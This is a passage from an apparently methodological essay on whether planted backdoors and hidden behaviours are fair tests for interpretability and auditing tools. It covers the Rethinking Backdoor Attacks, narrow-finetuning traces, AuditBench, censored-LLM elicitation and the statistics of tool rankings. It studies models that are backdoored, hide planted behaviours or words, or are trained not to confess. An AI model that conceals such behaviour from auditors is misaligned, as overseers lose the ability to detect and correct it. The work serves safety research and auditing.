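A tool's score on planted flaws combines its general ability to find flaws with any advantage it gets from the way they were planted, and only the general ability carries over to natural flaws. If tool A finds 70% of planted flaws but 40 of those percentage points come from the planting, it would find only 30% of natural flaws. Tool B, which finds 50% of planted flaws with no such advantage, would be better on natural flaws by 20 points. Testing on more planted flaws would measure each tool's total score more precisely but would not separate its two parts.

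### Triggers as unusually strong features

For their warning about strong associations, Casper and colleagues cite Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks*, who define a feature's strength by how much one more training example changes the network. Let g(k) be the network's average output on images that have the feature, after training on exactly k other images that have it. The strength is

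s(k) = g(k + 1) − g(k)

A backdoor has to be strong in this sense. The trigger does nothing without poisoned images and works with all p of them, so g(0) is low and g(p) is high. Each poisoned image must therefore add [g(p) − g(0)]/p on average, which is a lot when p is small. A network usually depends less on a natural association. A photograph of a fork often shows a plate and a table too, so the network can recognise food without learning much from the fork.

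Khaddaj and colleagues assumed that the trigger is the strongest feature in the data, then checked this in eight settings on CIFAR-10. For each, they trained 100,000 small networks on random subsets of the poisoned data and estimated how strongly the trigger affected each image. The AUROC, which is the chance that a random poisoned image scores higher than a random clean one (0.5 would be guessing), was at least 0.97 in seven settings. It was 0.61 in the eighth because the subsets already contained so many poisoned images that one more made no difference. With smaller subsets, it rose to 0.99.

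This check started from the known list of poisoned images, so it couldn't rule out a stronger feature elsewhere. Their search for the strongest feature without that list is a better test. Its scores had an AUROC between 0.74 and 0.96, so it mostly found the backdoor. In one setting, removing the highest-scoring tenth of the images and retraining raised accuracy on triggered images from 20% to 85%.

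None of this shows that strong features are easier for interpretability tools to find. Strength here means the effect of adding one more training image, not how the finished network responds to the trigger. In the 12-trigger benchmark, the style backdoors almost always worked but stayed hidden, while the object backdoors worked much less reliably but were the easiest to find.

Khaddaj and colleagues also give a reason to think planted and natural flaws are more alike than they look. They made hats into a backdoor by pasting them onto pictures of cats, without changing any labels. They also found that adding a tennis ball to a photograph can make an ordinary ImageNet classifier, trained on untampered data, answer "tennis ball". They argue that a trigger can't be distinguished from a natural feature without further assumptions. If so, planted triggers may differ from natural ones only in strength.

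### Traces of narrow training

A study of language models gives stronger evidence that a tool can succeed by detecting that a flaw was planted. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) studied 33 models that they or other researchers had trained on narrow material, such as false facts about baking or bad medical advice. They ran each model, and the original model it was trained from, on 10,000 ordinary web texts and recorded the internal activity at the first five tokens. They subtracted the original's activity from the trained model's and averaged the differences.

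The average difference was related to the planted material, even though the text was not. When Minder and colleagues translated the difference into words, between 20% and 80% of the top 20 words were relevant, depending on the kind of model. They also added the difference to the model's activity while it generated text. One model had acquired a preference for cats from training only on number sequences. With the difference added, its response to a request for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist mentioned a "cozy cat coffee".

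The language model GPT-5 acted as an investigator. It received these words and steered answers, and could send five prompts to the trained model and its original. It identified the broad purpose of the training for 91% of the models, and for 82% when it had the same information but could send no prompts. An investigator without the information identified the purpose for 39%, even with 50 prompts.

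Minder and colleagues think the cause is overfitting. If every training document is about cake, a model can predict the documents better by representing cake whatever the input. To test this, they replaced the trained model's activity along the direction of the average difference with the original model's activity. All three models tested then predicted the planted documents worse, and two predicted ordinary text better, as one would expect if the trace came from overfitting. The third model had changed so much that replacing its activity in almost any direction did some damage.

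Natural flaws probably don't leave such a trace, because they usually arise in training that covers many subjects. Minder and colleagues found little or no trace after broad training of the kind that turns a model into a chatbot, and a weakened trace after training on a fairly wide domain. Mixing in one ordinary, unrelated document for every ten planted ones also reduced the trace substantially, and with equal amounts the investigator no longer did well. But mixing isn't a dependable way to remove the trace, because one of the three models then learned the false facts less thoroughly, and Szablewski and colleagues found no consistent benefit from dilution.

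Planting can also leave a trace in a model's answers. *Believe It or Not* (2025) studies how deeply language models believe false facts learned from synthetic documents. It reports that asking such a model whether it has any surprising beliefs often exposes the planted fact. This works because the documents tended to describe the fact as surprising. An auditing tool that included this question would score well on these models, but training gives a model no reason to describe a natural false belief as surprising.

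### The value of a known answer

The main defence of planted flaws is that evaluators know what a tool should find, which they don't with natural flaws. If a tool can't reveal a smiley face that was planted as a trigger, they at least know it missed something that was there. Casper and colleagues note that interpretability tools have found comparatively few previously unknown bugs, so a ranking based on natural discoveries would rest on few cases. They present their benchmark as one source of evidence about a tool's value, not as a sufficient measure of it.

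Software testing researchers have faced the same choice between planted and natural flaws. They test fuzzers, which are programs that feed other programs huge numbers of generated inputs to try to make them crash. Bugs with known causes are scarce, so researchers inject artificial ones. In *Evaluating Synthetic Bugs*, Bundt, Fasano and colleagues (2022) ran eight fuzzers on 20 programs, using more than 80 years of processor time. The injected bugs were significantly easier to find than the natural ones. No fuzzer found any of the 50 publicly reported natural bugs in the programs.

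This is good evidence that success on injected bugs can overstate success on natural ones, but not that the order of the fuzzers changes, because all eight tied at zero on the natural bugs. The possible explanation is more worrying for a ranking, because the injected bugs were positioned very differently from the natural ones relative to the path that fuzzers usually follow through a program. A fuzzer that was good at leaving this path would therefore have got little credit for it.

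### What passing and failing show

If planted flaws are easier to find than natural ones, missing them should count heavily against a tool, and finding them only a little in its favour. Casper and colleagues warn that their task may be easier, but then say it isn't clear how strongly failure counts against a tool. Both positions can be right, depending on how the planted test differs from the real task.

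Suppose half of all tools are useful on natural flaws. The table gives the chance that a tool is useful after it passes or fails three invented tests.

| Planted test | Useful tools that pass | Useless tools that pass | Useful, given a pass | Useful, given a fail |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Easier version of the real task | 95% | 60% | 61% | 11% |
| Easy, but partly a different task | 70% | 60% | 54% | 43% |
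| Harder than the real task | 30% | 2% | 94% | 42% |

The first row is the usual argument. It assumes that nearly every useful tool passes, which isn't true if the test requires something that real debugging doesn't. In the 2023 benchmark, a tool could fail because the people surveyed couldn't recognise its pictures, even if an expert would have. The second row is closer to that situation, and it supports Casper and colleagues' caution.

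Their attribution test was closer to the first row, because the methods received images that already contained the trigger. Failing to beat an edge detector even with that help is a bad sign for a debugging tool. The style triggers may belong in the third row. No tool reliably revealed them, so failing to do so is weak evidence against any particular tool, but a tool that did reveal them would deserve attention.

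### Explaining behaviour nobody planted

In August 2026, Karvonen and colleagues published one of the few tests to use behaviour that nobody planted. They tested whether tools help predict the effect of a prompt edit. Because the correct answers weren't known in advance, they made each edit and measured what happened.

A language model read another model's responses to thousands of prompts, mostly from real conversations, and picked out unexpected behaviour. An investigator then edited each prompt in about 10 to 15 ways and sampled 30 new responses to each version. In one case, Google's Gemma 3 27B misdescribed the output of a short function called randomNum in 26 of 30 responses. When the investigator renamed the function's parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the error appeared in only one of 30, so the original names had apparently caused it.

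Each edit becomes a claim that the behaviour's frequency would change by at least 30 percentage points. The claim counts as true if the measured change was at least 50 points and false if it was at most 15. A predictor, another language model, reads the original conversation and estimates the probability that the claim is true. It may call one tool up to five times. Karvonen and colleagues tested activation oracles, sparse autoencoders and a natural-language autoencoder, which writes a short English passage describing the activity at each token.

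The next table gives the AUROC on 1,294 claims about Gemma. AUROC here is the chance that a true claim gets a higher probability than a false one.

| Predictor | Conversation only | Activation oracle | Natural-language autoencoder | Sparse autoencoder |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.814 | 0.810 | 0.808 | 0.812 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.819 | 0.810 | 0.812 | 0.809 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.793 | 0.784 | 0.654 | 0.746 |

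No tool helped any predictor, and two made Gemini considerably worse. Karvonen and colleagues also varied the number of tool calls and tokens for Opus. The effect stayed between −0.012 and +0.004, and every 95% interval included zero.

The tools did affect the predictors' answers. The natural-language autoencoder changed Opus's answer on 16% of true claims and 10% of false ones, usually towards "no effect". This lowered its accuracy on true claims from 73% to 63% and raised it on false ones from 74% to 81%. The descriptions often mentioned both the edited feature and the behaviour, but stated that one caused the other for only 3 of 479 true claims.

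Karvonen and colleagues contrast this with planted behaviours, where they say the same kinds of tools clearly help. A planted behaviour often shows up as an out-of-place concept. If a model is hiding the word "gold", for example, an investigator can look for active concepts that appear nowhere in the conversation. In the randomNum case, the cause was already in the prompt, so nothing was out of place, and the investigator needed to know which of many ordinary features mattered.

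This is a plausible way for a ranking to fail, but the contrast between planted and natural behaviours is less sharp than Karvonen and colleagues suggest. In AuditBench, one of the studies they cite for clear gains, white-box tools helped on the models that were easiest to audit but did worse than chat alone on those trained with KTO. The tasks also differ in more than the origin of the behaviour. Karvonen and colleagues' predictor is given the behaviour and a candidate cause to judge, whereas an auditor has to discover both. They didn't run planted behaviours through the same prediction test, which would show whether the difference in results comes from the behaviour's origin or from the task.

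Tools might still help people think of causes, but for four natural behaviours that one tool was used to explain, a person could probably have thought of the cause without it. The researchers who introduced the natural-language autoencoder had used it to explain these behaviours, which included a model answering an English prompt in Russian. Karvonen and colleagues described each behaviour to two older Claude models without giving the cause, and both models named the right cause within three guesses in at least 60% of attempts. The autoencoder may still have confirmed the explanations.

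### Cues the user doesn't know about

In an earlier study, *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) planted false cues in image classifiers, then tested whether tools could reveal a cue that the user didn't know to look for. Flaws unknown to the user are easy to confuse with natural ones, but these were planted.

The cues were a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes and a blurred background. Adebayo and colleagues counted a network as relying on a cue if adding the cue switched more than 85% of other images to the associated label. They compared these networks with normal ones on X-rays of hands and knees and on photographs of dogs.

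Attribution methods are scored by the similarity between heat maps, where 1 means identical. When the user knows the cue, the score compares the method's map with the cue's true location, so a high score is good. When the user doesn't know the cue, they see only images without it, and the score compares the faulty network's maps with a normal network's. A high score is then bad, because nothing in the maps would alert the user to the fault. These are the scores for the hospital tag.

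| Method | Hands: known / unknown | Knees: known / unknown | Dogs: known / unknown |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gradient | 0.65 / 0.37 | 0.51 / 0.32 | 0.71 / 0.42 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.66 / 0.39 | 0.49 / 0.33 | 0.76 / 0.41 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.67 / 0.35 | 0.47 / 0.35 | 0.79 / 0.39 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.81 / 0.75 | 0.76 / 0.66 | 0.88 / 0.64 |

Guided backpropagation is the best method for a known tag and the worst for an unknown one on all three datasets, so a benchmark that supplies images containing the trigger would rank it first. It also highlighted tags that the network didn't rely on, which makes its high score for known tags less impressive. The other three methods aren't necessarily good at revealing unknown cues, because two normal networks trained separately might also produce different maps.

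Adebayo and colleagues then asked 200 people to rate, from 1 to 5, how willing they would be to recommend a dog classifier. Without explanations, the median for faulty networks was 4. People who saw explanations but didn't know about the possible cues gave a median of 3 with each of the three tools tested, which is more cautious but not a rejection. The only group that rejected the faulty networks, with a median of 2, knew about the cues and used TCAV, which measures how much a network relies on a concept that the user names.

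Later work is less uniformly negative. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) proposes a way to compare different kinds of explanation on the same scale when the cue is unknown. According to its full title, some of them may be effective. Its evidence also comes from planted cues, so it is more relevant to unknown flaws than to natural ones.

### Censorship as a natural test

*Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (Casademunt, Cywiński et al., 2026) examines a natural flaw for which researchers can compile the correct answers. Chinese developers train their language models to censor subjects such as the 1989 Tiananmen Square protests. Two of the Qwen3 models often give false answers about these subjects but sometimes answer correctly, so they evidently have the knowledge. The researchers wrote 90 test questions and used an uncensored model to collect more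 than 1,500 facts that honest answers could contain.

The three techniques that most reliably made the Qwen3 models more truthful were text completion, showing them examples of truthful answers, and training them to be honest about unrelated subjects. A scaffolded form of text completion also came first in AuditBench. Its success there may have come partly from the models' training on planted documents, but the Qwen3 models never had that training, so their results are some evidence that the tool's strength on planted flaws carries over to natural ones.

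This comparison isn't strong evidence, because the two versions of the tool were used for different tasks. Casademunt and colleagues' prompt introduced the first speaker as a censored Chinese AI and had an "Unbiased AI" correct it. Someone who writes that prompt already suspects what the model is hiding, whereas AuditBench's investigator had to find that out.

Researchers who use natural flaws still face the problem of choosing what to test. Casademunt and colleagues preferred questions that sometimes drew false answers over those the models always refused. They expect that abliteration, which removes a model's tendency to refuse, would have won easily on the refused questions.

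### The comparison that would settle it

Researchers could answer the question by running the same tools on planted flaws and on natural ones, scoring them the same way, and comparing the two orders. Spearman's rank correlation measures the agreement:

ρ = 1 − 6 × Σd² / [k(k² − 1)]

Here k is the number of tools and d is the difference between a tool's two ranks. The result is 1 if the orders are identical, about 0 if they are unrelated, and −1 if one is the reverse of the other.

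No study from 2025 or 2026 seems to have tested the same tools on both planted and natural flaws. Sheshadri et al. ranked tools on planted behaviours only. Karvonen et al. and Casademunt et al. used behaviour that nobody had planted for a test, but neither group tried the same tools on a matching planted test.

Testing whether success on planted flaws predicts success on natural ones would take more than a handful of tools. With nine tools and a correlation of 0.6, a standard approximation gives a 95% interval from about −0.13 to 0.91, which is compatible with no relationship. With 30 tools, the interval would run from about 0.30 to 0.79. Noise in the rankings also pulls the correlation towards zero. If repeating each test with new flaws gave scores that correlated at only 0.5 with the first set, the correlation between planted and natural flaws would be only about 0.5, even if the true order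 of the tools were the same on both. Researchers would therefore have to repeat each test and measure how well its rankings agree before attributing a low correlation to the planting.

Researchers also need to confirm the natural flaws with a method other than the tools under test, or a tool would get credit for flaws that only it could have found. For image classifiers, they could paste an object such as Khaddaj and colleagues' tennis ball into many photographs and count how often the label changes. They could then run the feature synthesis tools on the same network without telling the people judging the images those tools produce what to expect. This would cover only natural flaws that somebody had already noticed, which may be easier to find than the rest.

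## How many triggers and networks a ranking needs

The number of planted flaws a ranking needs depends on the smallest difference between tools worth detecting and on how much the difference varies from one flaw to the next.

### Separating two tools

Let d be one tool's true average lead over another, and s the standard deviation of their paired differences. With n independent flaws, the standard error of the measured lead is s/√n. A test at the 5% level detects a difference if the measured lead is at least 1.96 standard errors from zero. Chance moves the measured lead around d, and 80% of the time it lands no more than 0.84 standard errors below d. For an 80% chance of detection, d therefore has to be at least 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.80 standard errors:

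d = 2.80 × s/√n, so n = 7.85 × s²/d²

In Lin and colleagues' six VGG-16 networks with a single backdoor, s was 0.17 for Guided Grad-CAM and LIME on IOU. Detecting the 0.105 lead they measured would take about 21 flaws, and a lead of 0.05 would take about 91.

Six networks give only a rough estimate of s. If the differences are normally distributed, the 95% interval for s runs from 0.11 to 0.42, so detecting the lead of 0.105 might take as few as 8 flaws or more than 120.

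The same formula gives very different answers for different pairs of tools in the 2023 benchmark.

| Comparison | s | Measured lead | Triggers needed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| RFLA-Perturb over target Fourier | 0.38 | 0.36 | about 9 |
| RFLA-Perturb over SNAFUE | 0.19 | 0.09 | about 37 |
| RFLA-Perturb over RFLA-Gen | 0.46 | 0.06 | about 470 |

These figures assume that the measured lead is the true lead. If the true lead is only two thirds as large, the requirement more than doubles. It is safer to set d in advance to the smallest lead that would change which tool someone uses.

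The formula also gives the smallest lead that a given number of triggers can reliably detect. For a typical pair of tools in the 2023 benchmark, s is about 0.38, so with 12 triggers the smallest detectable lead is about 0.3. The best of the nine tools led the worst by 0.36.

### Networks, triggers and judges

The flaws in the formula have to be independent, and flaws planted in one network may not be. Suppose a researcher trains N networks, plants T new triggers in each, and has K people judge each tool's output for each trigger. The variance of a lead is then

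Var(lead) = (2/N) × [U + V/T + W/(TK)]

As before, U is the variance of the tool-by-network interaction, V that of the tool-by-trigger interaction and W that of one person's answer. If a network costs c₁, each trigger in it c₂, and each extra judge c₃, the total cost is N × [c₁ + T(c₂ + Kc₃)]. The variance for a given budget is lowest when

T = √[(V/U) × (c₁/c₂)] and K = √[(W/V) × (c₂/c₃)]

The rest of the budget goes on more networks.

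This example uses V = 0.07 (estimated from the 2023 scores), W = 0.25 (its maximum) and U = 0.01 (a guess). If a network costs 100 units, a trigger 10 and a judge 1, the formulas give about eight triggers per network and six judges per trigger.

| Design | Cost | Standard error of a lead |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 network, 12 triggers, 100 judges | 1,420 | 0.18 |
| 6 networks, 8 new triggers in each, 6 judges | 1,368 | 0.09 |
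| 6 networks, the same 8 triggers in each, 6 judges | about the same | 0.15 |

The second design halves the error with slightly fewer resources. Most of that gain depends on using new triggers in each network. The resource figures are invented, but the best number of triggers per network isn't very sensitive to them because it depends on their square root. If each network took four times the resources, that number would only double.

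Adding more judges soon stops helping, because the choice of triggers is a much larger source of error. But six judges are too few to show how well a tool did on one trigger, because the standard error of a single score could be as high as 0.20.

### Training again with new seeds

A random seed fixes the chance elements of training, such as the order of the data, so the easiest way to get another network is to repeat the training with a new seed. In *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Bouthillier, Delaunay and colleagues (2021) measured how much results vary when these chance elements change. On five ordinary machine-learning tasks, they varied one source of chance at a time, with 200 training runs for each. The choice of data caused the most variation, and the network's random starting weights generally caused less than half as much.

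Changing only the starting weights leaves the runs highly correlated. Even in the task where this worked best, a large number of such runs was equivalent to only about two independent ones. Changing everything except the tuned settings, such as the learning rate, did much better, matching between 2 and 100 independent runs depending on the task. A hundred of these runs took 21 hours, compared with 1,070 hours when Bouthillier and colleagues repeated the tuning for each run.

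Their results concern learning algorithms, but the advice to vary as much as possible should also apply to interpretability tools. A researcher who retrains a backdoored network could also randomly choose new target labels, poisoned images and trigger positions.

Settings can affect a ranking more than seeds do. Hagmann, Meier and Riezler (2023), in *Towards Inferential Reproducibility of Machine Learning Research*, re-examined a method for training language models to summarise text. Its best version scored slightly higher than the best version of an older method on all three measures, but across all 30 combinations of settings and seeds the older method scored higher, by 44.15 to 41.06 on one measure. Seeds explained less than 1% of the variation in the new method's scores, while a single setting explained between 8% and 28%. The reversal didn't occur on a second dataset. For backdoors,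 the equivalent settings include the share of poisoned images and the number of passes over the data, and a researcher who varies only the seed won't see their effect.

### Thirty-six comparisons

Comparing every pair of nine tools takes 9 × 8/2 = 36 tests, and comparing every pair of AuditBench's 13 set-ups takes 78. If all the tools were equally good, testing at the 5% level would produce about two false positives in 36 tests and four in 78.

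The simplest correction, Bonferroni's, divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests. With 36 pairs, each needs a p-value below 0.0014. This keeps the chance of any false alarm at or below 5%, but it roughly doubles the number of flaws needed, from 21 to 43 for the VGG-16 lead of 0.105. Holm's version is never less powerful. It compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/36, the next with 0.05/35 and so on, and stops at the first p-value that misses its threshold.

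None of the 36 leads in the 2023 benchmark would remain statistically significant after either correction. The clearest, RFLA-Perturb's lead over target Fourier, has a p-value of about 0.008. That is weaker evidence if the comparison was picked because it showed the clearest difference in the table.

Researchers can run far fewer tests if they decide in advance which pairs matter. AuditBench's main question is whether each of 12 tools improves on chat alone. Answering it takes 12 tests, while comparing every pair would take 78. Bouthillier and colleagues say that choosing a winner in a competition with hundreds of entrants is bound to be somewhat arbitrary, and they recommend highlighting every method that can't be distinguished from the best one.

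### The winner's inflated score

The tool with the highest score is likely to have been lucky. Suppose nine tools are equally good and their scores have independent errors, each with a standard error of 0.06. The highest of nine draws from a normal distribution is on average 1.485 standard deviations above the mean, so on average the winner would score about 0.09 above its true value and lead the runner-up by 0.03. With 13 tools, the winner's score would be inflated by 0.10.

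The inflation is smaller when the tools really differ, because the best tool then needs less luck to rank first. Some inflation remains, though, and adding judges won't remove it if the luck comes from the choice of triggers.

Retesting the leading tools on new triggers removes the bias that comes from picking the winner by its score on the first set. A tool that won because it happened to suit the first set is unlikely to suit the second equally well by chance, so its second score is a fair estimate. The second round can also take less work per trigger, because it compares only the leading tools. If the researchers also train new networks, they can check whether the winner simply suited the first network.

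In the 2023 benchmark, Casper and colleagues first tested seven existing tools and found that RFLA-Perturb did best. They then built RFLA-Gen and SNAFUE on the same approach and tested them on the same 12 triggers. If RFLA-Perturb did best partly because its patches happened to suit those triggers, SNAFUE may have benefited from the same luck, because it starts from the same kind of patches.

### The probability that each tool is best

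A mixed-effects model can take several of these problems into account at once. It describes each score in the table as a sum:

score = overall mean + tool + trigger + network + tool × trigger + tool × network + error

If the ranking is meant to apply to other triggers and networks like the ones tested, then triggers and networks are random factors, like the words in Clark's argument. Hagmann and colleagues' method tests whether the tools differ at all by fitting the model with and without the tool effect and comparing how probable each version makes the data. Such models can also be fitted when some scores are missing. *DECoVaC* (2019) proposes the same kind of model for relating seeds, settings and repeated runs.

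The 2023 scores come from one network, so they allow only a simpler version with tools, triggers and their interaction. If the tools are treated as random too, the variance between them is about 0.0115. The interaction and judging error together have a variance of 0.071, or 0.0059 after averaging over 12 triggers. The share of the variation in the tools' averages that reflects real differences is therefore

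0.0115 / (0.0115 + 0.0059) = 0.66

Hagmann and colleagues quote a convention under which reliability between 0.5 and 0.75 is moderate and above 0.9 is excellent. Reaching 0.9 here would take about 55 triggers, even if the network made no difference.

The model also corrects for the luck that may have raised the top tool's average. It moves every tool's average towards the overall mean of 0.29, leaving it at 66% of its original distance from that mean. The corrected averages and their uncertainty give the probability that each tool is the best.

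| Tool | Average | Corrected average | Probability of being best |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| RFLA-Perturb | 0.47 | 0.41 | 49% |
| RFLA-Gen | 0.42 | 0.37 | 22% |
| SNAFUE | 0.39 | 0.35 | 14% |
| Target CPPN | 0.37 | 0.35 | 11% |
| The other five | 0.12 to 0.30 | 0.18 to 0.30 | 4% |

These probabilities are approximate because the calculation treats the estimated variances as exact and the tools' interactions with triggers as unrelated, even though RFLA-Perturb and SNAFUE tend to do better on the same triggers. The probabilities also apply only to this network. But they are more useful than a ranking alone, because they show that RFLA-Perturb is the tool most likely to be the best, with a probability of at most one half.

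Bouthillier and colleagues instead recommend estimating the probability that one method beats another in a single paired trial. They call a method better if the lower end of the 95% interval for this probability is above 0.5 and the upper end is above 0.75. In their simulations, this rule missed about 30% of real improvements, while requiring a fixed minimum difference between the methods' averages missed about 90%.

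By this measure, RFLA-Perturb isn't ahead of RFLA-Gen. It wins on only 5 of the 12 triggers, and its higher average comes from very large wins on the fork and the clownfish. Against SNAFUE it wins on 10 of 12. The interval for that win rate is 0.52 to 0.98, which passes the test before correction for multiple comparisons. Someone who can try only one tool on one trigger may care more about the chance of winning than the average.

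### Tuning on the flaws used for ranking

A tool can also gain an unfair advantage if researchers tune it on the same backdoors used to rank it. Casper and colleagues tuned TABOR for their ImageNet backdoors, though it still finished seventh. Lin and colleagues avoided the problem by using every tool's default settings, but they acknowledge other settings might give better results.

Sheshadri and colleagues' headline averages include the 12 models they used for tuning. They don't state this, but the percentages show it. Each average would cover 896 runs with those models and 704 without them. The published success rate with Petri's transcripts is 30.9%, which matches 277 successes out of 896. No whole number of successes out of 704 rounds to 30.9%, since 217 gives 30.8% and 218 gives 31.0%. The 53.2% rate for scaffolded user sampling is also possible with 896 runs but not with 704.

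This makes little difference to the leading tool, scaffolded text completion. The 12 models have a weight of 12/56 in the average, so tuning would have had to raise the tool's success rate on them by 105 percentage points to explain its overall lead of 22.5 points.

The white-box tools' one success is less certain. They beat chat alone by 6.7 points on models trained on documents with the weaker training against confessions, but 6 of those 14 models were used to develop the tools. If that raised the tools' scores on those six by an average of about 16 points, it would account for the whole gain. Some evidence suggests the effect was smaller. Another six development models were trained on conversations, and in their group the white-box tools did about as well as chat alone. Sheshadri and colleagues also tuned the tools with quick tests of their output instead of full investigations. They report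 results for every tool on every model, so readers can recalculate the averages without the 12 development models.

In future benchmarks, researchers could split the flaws before anyone tunes a tool and keep one part for the final ranking. For AuditBench, splitting by behaviour would be better than splitting by model, because no behaviour would then appear in both parts.

### The cost of more networks

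*Quantifying Variance in Evaluation Benchmarks* (2024) points out that researchers rarely measure the variation in their benchmarks. An obvious reason is the computation required, which is a serious obstacle if every network has to be trained from scratch. Planting a backdoor usually takes much less. Casper and colleagues needed two passes over the data and no parallel graphics processors. Lin and colleagues used 36 backdoored networks and ran their experiments on an Nvidia T4, a modest graphics processor.

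Sheshadri and colleagues planted each behaviour in a language model by training a small set of added weights, with one pass over the data. They retrained the models affected by the KTO fault, so they could evidently afford a second round of training. They describe the investigations as expensive. Testing 13 set-ups 16 times each on one model, at 25,000 tokens a run, takes 5.2 million tokens, not counting the tools' output. With fewer runs per model, the same budget would cover more behaviours.

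The same is true of human judges. The 2023 surveys collected 10,800 answers about the nine individual tools. With six judges for each tool and trigger, that many answers would cover 200 triggers, which could be spread over 25 networks. With the earlier variance figures, the standard error of a lead would fall from 0.18 to 0.04. The researchers would have to run every tool on about 17 times as many triggers, which could take a long time for the slower tools. They could reduce the work by testing all nine on a small set first and only the best few on the rest.

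### Three verdicts

How confidently a report words its verdict should depend on the evidence. The examples below use published scores.

When the evidence is weak, the verdict should describe the result without recommending a tool for other triggers:

RFLA-Perturb had the highest average on these 12 triggers in one network, 0.06 above RFLA-Gen. The 95% interval for that difference on triggers of this kind runs from −0.23 to 0.35. Either tool could therefore be better on other such triggers, which is a reason to use both where possible.

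Moderate evidence supports a recommendation that names its limits:

RFLA-Perturb is probably better than target Fourier at finding triggers like these. It led by 0.36, with a 95% interval from 0.11 to 0.60. But all the triggers were in one network, and nobody has repeated the comparison with new triggers.

Strong evidence supports a plain statement, but the verdict still has to name the task and the measure:

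LIME is better than Guided Grad-CAM at removing small patch triggers from images. It restored the correct label more often in all 18 networks tested, which covered three architectures, and the average difference was 0.31 (95% interval 0.21 to 0.40). However, this measure doesn't penalise highlighting too much of the image, and Guided Grad-CAM locates the triggers more precisely.
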